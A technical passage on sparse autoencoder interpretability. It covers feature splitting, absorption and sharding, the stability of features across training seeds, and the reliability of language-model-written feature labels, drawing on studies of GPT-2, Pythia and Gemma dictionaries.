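Suppose a model represents a comma as the sum of two directions, one for punctuation in general and one for commas. A dictionary with a feature for each direction needs two active features on every comma. A wider dictionary can have a separate feature for each punctuation mark, with the general direction already included in each feature's decoder direction, so it needs only one active feature per mark. The training loss penalizes active features but not dictionary width, so it favours this second solution, called feature splitting, and the general punctuation feature can disappear. The model may still use the general direction, but the dictionary now contains it only as a shared component of several features.

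Merging reduces the number of active features in the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine features, one for each combination, need only one active. The French law feature in the earlier example arose from properties that often occur together, but colours and shapes can merge even if they are independent, provided the dictionary has room for the combinations. The merged dictionary has a "blue square" feature but no "blue" feature, so counting blue things requires adding up three features, one for each shape.

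A dictionary that is too narrow also merges concepts, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) traces to the reconstruction error. When two correlated concepts have to share one feature, a direction between them gives a lower squared error than a direction that reconstructs one concept perfectly and ignores the other. A wider dictionary reduces this merging but leaves more room for splitting and for combinations.

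### What a wider dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger SAE captures more concepts or only divides the same ones differently. They added features from a larger SAE, one at a time, to a smaller SAE for the same layer, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rose, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now included it twice. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

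The similarity of decoder directions predicted fairly well whether a feature would reduce the error. In GPT-2, features tended to reduce it if their closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7. In Gemma the threshold was about 0.4. When the GPT-2 dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features (43%) were below the threshold. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure" and had no close counterpart among the 768. On tokens where it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

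*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as about one-third of features being new each time the width doubles. If that held for Gemma, a dictionary of 32,768 features would have about 10,900 new ones, and the other 21,800 would represent what 16,384 features represented in the dictionary half as wide. A text could therefore activate more distinct features in the wider dictionary even if those features covered no more concepts.

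The features in the larger dictionary that were not new could replace similar ones in the smaller dictionary, but often only in groups. Sometimes several features from the larger dictionary replaced one from the smaller, as we would expect from splitting. Others each resembled several features in the smaller dictionary, which suggests merging. The swaps almost always lowered L0.

Leask and colleagues also tested whether features can be broken into smaller parts. They trained a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, to rebuild each direction from about 4 of 2,304 new ones. The feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check whether the decompositions made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked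 which of five features they belonged to. It answered correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The new directions explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so they miss much of what distinguishes one feature from another. The model could also have an Einstein feature whose direction is close to those for science and German. The experiment is therefore better evidence that features overlap in content than that the smaller parts are the model's real units. Overlap alone is still a problem for a count that treats "Einstein" and "scientist" as two separate things. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width is likely to give a complete list of indivisible features, though they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

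### How a specific feature silences a general one

In feature absorption, the general feature survives but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that a sparsity penalty rewards it. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The word "short" always starts with S, so f₂ never occurs without f₁. Consider two SAE features:

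- a general one with encoder row f₁ − δf₂ and decoder direction f₁
- a specific one with encoder row f₂ and decoder direction f₂ + δf₁

Here δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). On other words that start with S, the activation is f₁, and only the general feature fires, at strength 1. On "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂. The general feature fires at 1 − δ and the specific one at 1, which gives the reconstruction

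(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the two strengths add up to 2 − δ, so more absorption means a lower L1 penalty. If every decoder direction must have length 1, the specific feature has to fire at √(1 + δ²) instead, and the total still falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. A penalty on the number of active features also favors absorption, but it drops all at once when the general feature stops firing and "short" needs one feature instead of two.

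In simulations, the general feature sometimes fired weakly instead of not firing at all. When its strength varied slightly from sample to sample, it fired at 0.22 or 0.12 in cases where the true value was 1 or 0.9. When the specific concept occurred with the general one only 95% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1. An analyst who counts a feature as active only above a cut-off can record this partial absorption as a complete miss.

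### Measuring absorption with first letters

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letter of a word, a concept with answers that are easy to check. They gave the model examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word. To find a direction for each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at that word, and they took the SAE feature most similar to the probe as the letter's main feature. They used Gemma 2 2B with all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

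No Gemma Scope dictionary matched the probe. At low L0, the letter features were usually right when they fired but missed many words. At high L0, they missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones. Some letters were also split across features. For example, one dictionary had separate features for words beginning with capital L and lowercase l. Such a split has little effect on a count if the analyst finds both features.

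Absorption is harder to notice. At layer 3, feature 6510 fired on most words starting with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the probe direction. Removing feature 1085's contribution made the model much less confident that "short" starts with S. Removing only the part of that contribution outside the probe direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore using letter information that the dictionary had stored in a feature for one word.

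Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. A token counts as absorbed if all the letter's main features are inactive and one other feature, at least slightly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. This rate probably underestimates absorption, since it excludes partial absorption and absorption by several features together. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

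Later measurements come from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard SAE tests that includes the first-letter task. Neuronpedia lists a mean absorption rate of 8% for the Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features and an L0 of about 80. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports about 5% at layers 6 and 10 of the same model. But Bussmann and colleagues measured 49% for a BatchTopK dictionary at layer 12 with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40. *SAEBench* also found that absorption got worse as Gemma Scope dictionaries grew from 16,000 to a million features, although reconstruction and the scores for automatic labels improved. Choosing a dictionary by those two measures could therefore lead to more absorption.

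Most of this evidence concerns spelling, and the rates may differ for subjects such as law or medicine. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts in GPT-2.

### A false difference between two sets of texts

In an invented example, two sets of texts each contain 1,000 tokens that are women's names, and we count how often a general feature for women's names fires. The names in set A are varied, and specific features have absorbed 5% of them. In set B, 400 of the tokens are "Lily", which has its own feature, so absorption is 40%. Bussmann and colleagues found a similar gap in a general feature's coverage in a small model trained on children's stories. A general feature for female words fired on "Lily" and "Sue" in a dictionary of 300 features, but its counterpart in a dictionary of 1,000 did not, because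 both names had their own features.

| | Women's names | General feature fires | Absorbed by specific features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Set B | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

The general feature fires 37% less often in set B, although women's names are equally common in both sets. If we treat the tokens as independent, the gap of 350 is about 20 standard errors, so a significance test would strongly support a difference in name frequency that doesn't exist. More text from the same sources would make the false result look more certain.

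If N tokens have the concept and a fraction a of them is absorbed, the general feature fires N(1 − a) times. The same error can hide a real difference between the sets. If set B contained 1,583 names instead of 1,000, the general feature would fire about 950 times in both sets.

The 8% absorption rate in the Gemma Scope dictionary is an average over many words, but absorption is concentrated on the words that have their own features. A set of texts that uses one of these words repeatedly can therefore have a much higher rate.

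### Why an optimal dictionary cannot keep both

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives splitting and absorption from conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet. The loss is squared error plus an L1 penalty, and the activations can take whatever nonnegative values minimise it, without the limits of an encoder. At an optimum, no small change to the activations can lower the loss, and this restricts which features can coexist.

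For two features, the condition is fairly simple. Let z be the activation of feature 2 on a token and m its average over all tokens. Calculate

(z − m) / m

for every token on which feature 1 is off, and note the lowest and highest values. If θ is the angle between the two decoder directions, −cos θ must lie between those values.

If feature 1 is "dog" and feature 2 is "labrador", then "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, so z is always 0 and the only value is −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a complete "dog" feature and a separate "labrador" feature. If the "dog" feature doesn't fire on labradors, z is high on some of the tokens where it is off. As long as labradors are rare, the values then run from −1 to above 1, and any angle is allowed. Replacing "dog" with a feature for each breed also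 satisfies the condition. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the pieces covers all the dogs that have no feature of their own.

The analysis also suggests that features can keep splitting as the dictionary gets wider. If a token activates two features, a single feature pointing in the direction of the token's activation can reconstruct that activation with a lower L1 penalty. With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary can give every data point its own feature. A missing general feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the general concept, because the loss would remove the feature even if the model had the concept.

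Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. There were no violations among 14 million pairs of features on that text, and none on English Wikipedia. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they became more common when the SAE was applied to layers further from layer 8. On French Wikipedia, for example, a feature for French loan words fired very widely, including every time a feature for words like "as" fired. A feature that encoded islands and beaches in OpenWebText fired on nested indentation in code.

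These violations matter for comparisons between languages. A feature that picks out occasional French words in English text is of little use for counting loan words in a French article, and its relation to other features also changes. The absence of violations on the training text is weaker evidence that the dictionary is sound there. For rare features, the two-feature condition can hold even when the features overlap almost completely, for example if "labrador" fires strongly on just one token where "dog" does not fire. The theory covers an idealised L1 dictionary and the test used GPT-2, so we also don't know how often JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma would fail.

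### Duplicates that fire in different places

Two features can also have nearly the same decoder direction. If they fired on the same tokens, the SAE could merge them and use one fewer active feature on each token. If they fire on different tokens, each token still needs only one of them, so the sparsity penalty is no higher than for a single feature. The penalty therefore neither discourages nor directly encourages such duplicates. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, and suggest that methods for preventing dead features may encourage it by making otherwise unused features fire.

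Their clearest example comes from a TopK dictionary of about 65,000 features for Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In the sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the test word "aim" by a similar amount. Whether the two features are duplicates depends on what we want to count, because they respond to different words but have similar effects on the model's output.

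Among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, an average of 21.5% fired on largely separate tokens. In another 15.3%, one feature fired almost only where the other did, so adding their firings would count many tokens twice. The dense features that Sun and colleagues found in opposite pairs are a related case, since each pair describes one quantity.

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and found that near-duplicates are more common among the features that contribute most to the total activation. In the median SAE, the top quarter of features by this measure had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per feature as the average active feature. These features also seemed slightly less likely to stand for a single concept. A language model given a feature's description correctly ranked three texts by how strongly they activated the feature 61.8% of the time for the top quarter and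 64.1% for the rest. The gap was not significant for JumpReLU SAEs, the type used in Gemma Scope.

### How much Matryoshka training helps

Bussmann and colleagues argue that absorption comes from the usual training objective and is not an unavoidable limit of SAEs. Their Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B reconstructs each activation five times, using the first 2,048 features, then the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all 65,536. Suppose a general feature for women's names is among the first 2,048 and the "Lily" feature comes later. If the general feature did not fire on "Lily", the first reconstruction would omit the information that this is a woman's name, and the training loss would rise. Training therefore favors keeping the general feature active on "Lily".

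At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 5%, compared with 49% for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary of the same width. It needed one feature per letter on average instead of three, but its explained variance was 70% instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. The improvement over the narrow Gemma Scope dictionary would be much smaller, because that dictionary's absorption rate was already 8%. The main benefit is that a Matryoshka dictionary can be wide without losing so many of its general features.

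Nesting doesn't prevent a specific feature from absorbing a general one in the same part of the dictionary, since both are available for the same reconstructions. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that features can also remain redundant or combine several concepts, and can differ between training runs. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, but with JumpReLU and different settings, so its absorption rate may not be 5%.

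Less absorption also introduces double counting. If the general feature fires on all 1,000 names in set B and the "Lily" feature still fires on 400 of them, adding up the firings of features about women's names gives 1,400 firings for 1,000 names.

### Counting groups of features

We can reduce both errors by grouping the features that respond to a concept and counting each token once if any feature in the group fires. In the invented example, grouping the general feature with the specific ones gives a count of 1,000 for both sets, with or without Matryoshka training.

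It is difficult to identify which features belong to the same family. Leask and colleagues linked features with similar decoder directions, which works for many splits and duplicates. But a cosine threshold of 0.7 would probably have missed the "short" feature, whose similarity to the "starts with S" probe was only 0.12. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines families as features that tend to fire together. This definition would capture a general feature and a specific one that fire on the same tokens, but absorption and sharding produce related features that rarely fire together.

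Labelled tokens help to find the features that both methods miss. We can take tokens known to have the concept, select those on which the general feature does not fire, and see which other features do. *A Geometric View* reports that labels and activations are enough to measure absorption without training a probe, and found absorption on 35% of the tokens for one letter.

Adding features to a group also adds their mistakes. A "Lily" feature that fires on the flower would inflate the count of women's names, and ten features that each fire wrongly on 0.1% of tokens could together add errors on up to 1%. The group should therefore also be checked on tokens without the concept, and fixed before anyone compares the two sets of texts. A merged feature such as "blue square" belongs in the groups for both "blue" and "square". Each group can still give a sensible count, but adding the counts would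 count every blue square twice.

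## Whether retraining finds the same features

Each dictionary comes from one training run, which starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a run with another seed learns different features, a feature count may describe the run rather than the model. Suppose 400 features in one dictionary fire on a set of legal texts. A second dictionary might also have about 400 such features, even if few of them resemble the first 400. The count would then be reproducible even though the list of the model's "legal features" changed from run to run. Checking whether this happens requires a way to recognise the same feature in two dictionaries.

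### What makes two features the same

The entries of a dictionary have no natural order, so feature 12 in one run does not correspond to feature 12 in another. Most studies compare decoder directions and count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Many-to-one matching pairs each feature in the first dictionary with the closest one in the second, so several features can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each partner only once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. The choice between them seems to matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

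The cosine between two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream has a standard deviation of only 0.036, so two features almost never reach a cosine of 0.7 by chance. But a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the matched features can differ.

Another approach ignores directions and compares the tokens on which the features fire. If f and g are the activations of the two features on the same tokens, their activation similarity is

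average of (f × g) / √(average of f² × average of g²).

Activation similarity is 1 if two features always fire together in a fixed proportion, and 0 if they never fire together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that activation similarity and decoder similarity can differ completely, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. For example, a feature for law in English texts and one for law in French texts could have the same decoder direction but never fire on the same token, so their decoder similarity would be 1 and their activation similarity 0. The reverse can happen when two properties always occur together at equal strength. One dictionary's feature for the first property then fires on the same tokens as the other dictionary's feature for the second, even if their directions are perpendicular.

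We can also remove each feature's contribution and compare the resulting changes in the model's output. If the output depended linearly on the activation, the similarity between these changes would equal the features' activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between their directions' effects on the output. Features that never fire together would then have a similarity of zero, however close their directions. Real models are not linear, so this is only an approximation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the vision model DINOv2, recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass such an output test. It found that the share of passing pairs rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so a match in direction is better evidence of a shared effect at some layers than at others.

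Activation similarity is the most relevant measure for a count of how often a feature fires. But most of the evidence below uses decoder directions, which researchers can compare without running text through the model.

### How much two runs have in common

The best-known test is in Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched features one-to-one twice, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings and both similarities were at least 0.7. This criterion is stricter than matching by decoder direction alone.

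Two dictionaries of 32,768 features each, trained on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. The overlap was 30% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with about 131,000 features per dictionary. The Llama dictionaries were also trained on MLP outputs, so the result may not carry over to dictionaries trained on the residual stream.

The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as more training runs were compared. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary still had no counterpart in the other eight. Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to the decline and concluded that some features would probably never have a counterpart. Some of the unmatched features were still interpretable. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict fairly well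 where it fired. Its assigned partner in a second dictionary had a similarity of just 0.10, so a search for legal features there would have missed it.

The overlap fell when the dictionary was wider or when more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training. Very small dictionaries can be much more consistent. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 15 features on activations averaged over each sentence, to sort the steps in a model's reasoning into categories. Across five seeds, 93% of the features matched, or about 14 out of 15. This is a good result for a taxonomy of reasoning steps, but it is weak evidence about the consistency of a dictionary with a thousand times as many features for individual tokens.

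*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) measured the effect of width more directly. Its SAEs decompose the output of text-embedding models, not residual streams. These models produce one vector for a whole text. The table shows how many features matched between SAEs trained with two different seeds on Google's gemini-embedding-2, with decoder directions matched one-to-one.

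| Width | Features active per text | Share matched | Number matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 470 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 3,564 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 17,856 |

The share of features that match falls with width, but their number rises from 470 to almost 18,000. The percentage alone can therefore make a wide dictionary look less reliable than a narrow one, even when it contains far more reproducible features. The widest SAE also had twice as many active features, which may account for some of the fall.

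### Features that persist as the dictionary grows

Peng and colleagues offer a theory of why some features recur. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" directions. Their other conditions include a suitable limit on the number of active features and enough variety in how the atoms occur together. Under these conditions, they prove that a good enough dictionary of limited width must include the most common atoms, and that a wider one keeps those and adds rarer ones.

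The theory predicts that many features of a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one, though Peng and colleagues accept that some features split as dictionaries grow. They trained dictionaries with up to 131,072 features for two embedding models. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73% of features for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. In dictionaries of 16,384 features or more, common features were much more likely to persist than rare ones.

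Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across sparse autoencoders trained on different collections of text. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the match was usually 0% and never above 15%. Similar training data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the agreement between the sparse autoencoders.

These results fit the theory, but they don't establish that the atoms exist, because a dictionary can also find common combinations of properties in every run. We would also have to repeat the experiments on residual streams before we could apply the percentages to Gemma Scope or Llama Scope.

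### Stable and unstable features in GPT-2

Two runs are too few to show whether a missing feature is usually missing or was absent by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 were active per token. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's direction. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

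About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they recurred almost always, and 10% were unstable, meaning they almost never recurred. The average feature reappeared in about three-quarters of runs. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Multiplied by the number of features in each group, these rates mean that the roughly 8,550 stable features account for about 38 of the 64 features active on an average token, and the 1,600 unstable ones for about 3. Instability therefore affects a count of activations much less than a count of distinct features, which includes each feature once however often it fires.

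Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the two groups matter by removing random samples of features from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features activate less often and more weakly. Removing the unstable features still reduced explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable features did considerably more damage.

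Unstable features also seem to respond to different things than stable ones. They often fire on fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while many stable features fire on phrases such as "so as to". Among features whose automatic labels predicted their activations reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in the labels of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. A count of spelling features would therefore depend more on the seed than a count of phrase features would.

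Suvorikova and colleagues found a related pattern with activation similarity. They ranked the features of SAEs for three small language models by energy, the average squared activation. The weakest features, which together had 10% of the total energy, accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement between runs. The strongest features, which had half of the energy, accounted for 16–29%.

### Different features in the same subspace

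An unstable feature's direction may be missing from another dictionary even though the dictionary covers the same part of the activation space. Take a space with three dimensions and a dictionary with one feature along each axis. A second dictionary has the directions

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

These are also perpendicular and have length 1. The highest similarity between a feature in the first dictionary and one in the second is 2/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets of directions span the whole space. The first dictionary represents the activation (4, 1, 1) with three active features, at strengths 4, 1 and 1. The second uses two, both at strength 3. The number of active features depends on the dictionary, but the squared length of the activation is 18 in both cases.

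Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues used the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features to approximate the unstable features of another run. This worked almost as well as using the second run's own main directions. A classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder directions in one dictionary also recognised them about equally well in another.

The shared subspace is far too large to treat as one concept. Samples of unstable features used about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59–65%), as estimated by effective rank. Equally large samples of stable features used about 80%.

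An experiment with artificial data shows that a feature can be unstable across training runs even if it reflects a real direction. Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of those directions in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but features for the 20 crowded directions reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is evidence that crowding can make features unstable, though there may be other causes in real models.

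### Results on Gemma and other models

The same team repeated the experiment on other layers, widths and models. The table gives some of the results, all for TopK SAEs on the residual stream.

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 features | Stable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 65,536 features | Stable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% | 8.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% | 4.0% | 43.3% |
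| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% | 46.8% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% | 2.1% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% | 2.0% | 50.9% |

In Gemma 2 2B, about half or more of the features almost always recurred after retraining, even in the wider dictionaries, and very few almost never did. This is much better than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose report for Llama, but the two studies differ in the model, the place in the model, the dictionary width and the strictness of the matching rule. Other layers may not behave like Gemma's. In Pythia, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% as the dictionary grew.

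The type of SAE also affects how stable the features are. On GPT-2, a JumpReLU dictionary with an L0 of 58 had 3% unstable and 62% stable features, compared with 10% and 52% for a TopK dictionary with an L0 of 64. The two had nearly the same explained variance. A ReLU dictionary with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so its features may be somewhat more reproducible than TopK features, though nobody seems to have measured this for the released dictionaries.

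A high stability score can also come from having fewer features. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK training on Pythia-70M. The share of live features that met a strict criterion for recurring across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, but the penalty killed about 90% of the dictionary. They suspect that much of the benefit came from this reduction, and that training a smaller dictionary might have had a similar effect.

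### Are all the dictionaries equally valid?

One reply to these findings is that SAEs were never meant to produce a unique list of features. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Two dictionaries can then differ without either being wrong, as two maps can divide a country into different regions. On this view, the legal citation feature is useful if it detects legal citations, even if it doesn't appear in another run.

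I find this argument convincing for claims about a particular feature, which researchers can test on new texts. It doesn't help determine how many concepts Gemma represents. If several equally valid decompositions have different numbers of active features, each number describes its decomposition rather than Gemma itself.

The reply also overstates how free the choice of features is. If the activations did not constrain the features, we would not expect half of them to recur in at least 95% of runs. Dictionaries that seem equally valid by the usual scores also may not be equally good. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on different amounts of text with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK dictionary trained on 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the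 reference, but only 29% of its features matched the reference's by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 5 million tokens, the predictions were still only modestly worse, but 2% of the features matched.

A feature that recurs across runs is less likely to be an accident of one run, but it can still be a product of the method, so recurrence doesn't prove that the feature corresponds to something the model uses. All the runs share the same loss and usually the same training text. If merging "in French" and "about law" into one feature lowers the loss, the merged feature will probably appear with every seed. Absorption could recur for the same reason.

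### Repeating a count over several dictionaries

The simplest precaution is to run the same texts through several dictionaries that differ only in their seed, repeat the count for each, and report the spread as well as the average. More text cannot replace the extra runs. In an experiment with five tiny SAEs, Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether the runs disagreed more on children's stories about families than on stories about animals. The choice of seeds contributed about twice as much uncertainty as the choice of stories, and adding stories would have reduced only the latter.

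Researchers can also count only features that recur across training runs. This requires more than a couple of runs, because a feature with a 70% chance of reappearing in each new dictionary will still appear in all of four new dictionaries 24% of the time. The extra dictionaries also need to be trained on enough text. The results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a dictionary trained on little text may lack features that a longer run would have found, which would make the original look less reproducible than it is.

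Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the pooled features of many runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary on about 2 million tokens. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary dictionary, with nearly the same explained variance. The pooled list is more reproducible, but it leaves out most features that only a few runs find by design, so a low count of rare features in it would be weak evidence that the model has few of them.

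When retraining changes the individual features but not the subspace they span, it makes more sense to measure the subspace. One measure is the squared length of each activation's projection onto it, which was 18 for both dictionaries in the three-dimensional example. This measures how strong a text's activations are within the subspace, but not how many concepts are involved. Groups of related features are a compromise between individual features and the whole subspace, since a group can keep its meaning when its members change from run to run. Researchers can use the same labelled tokens to find the group's members in each dictionary.

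The public dictionaries are of limited use for checking whether retraining finds the same features. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same seed. Two of its dictionaries may therefore agree partly because they share a seed, so counting features in both is not an independent repetition. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for some configurations, so researchers can repeat those counts on Gemma 3 without training a new SAE.

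## What a feature's label is worth

A public dictionary has tens of thousands of features, so someone who wants to count the ones about deception will probably search the published labels for that word and count how often the matching features fire. The result depends on the labels as well as the model and the dictionary. A language model usually writes these labels from a few dozen short passages.

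### How language models write and score labels

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open version of the usual procedure and applied it to SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded where each feature fired in 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they showed 40 passages of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, marked the active tokens and listed their strengths, and asked the model for a short description of the pattern. In a dictionary with 131,072 features and an L0 of 50, the average feature would fire about 3,800 times in such a sample, so 40 passages cover about 1% of its activations.

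A language model also scores the label by using it to predict activations on other passages. In a detection test, the model predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In a fuzzing test, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature fires on them. In simulation, an older test that takes much more compute, the model predicts the activation strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

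For the Gemma dictionary with 131,072 features, labels had a median score of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. Labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both, and labels for an SAE with untrained, random weights scored about 0.55. Label scores can therefore distinguish a trained dictionary from a completely random one, but the typical label is far from a perfect description. Labelling a million features cost about $200, while scoring them by detection or fuzzing would cost about 30 times as much.

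### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

If a feature labelled "deception" also fires on magic tricks and plot twists, the label is too narrow, and counting the feature's activations overstates how often the texts deal with deception. If the feature fires only on insurance fraud, the label is too broad, and the count misses most deception.

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish labels that are too narrow from labels that are too broad. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't. A narrow label that fits 50 of the activating passages and none of the others is right for 150 of the 200, or 75%. A broad label that fits all 100 activating passages and 50 of the others also scores 75%. For a count of activations, the more useful figure is the share of activating passages that fit the label, which is 50% for the narrow label and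 100% for the broad one.

Testing on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages also makes broad labels look better than they are. A label that fits 80% of the activating passages and 5% of the others has an accuracy of 87.5% on such a test. But if the feature fires in 1% of passages in ordinary text, 0.8% of all passages fit the label and activate the feature, while 4.95% fit the label without activating it. The feature would then fire in only about 14% of the passages that fit its label, so its not firing on a text is very weak evidence that the text is not about the subject.

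Non-activating passages picked at random rarely contain the same words as the activating ones, so they can't show whether a feature responds to lying or just to the word "lie". Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for harder counterexamples among passages that activate features with similar decoder directions.

### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

Many labelling systems show the language model only the passages with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels were less accurate on average than labels based on passages from the whole range of strengths. Their accuracy also fell faster as the activations got weaker.

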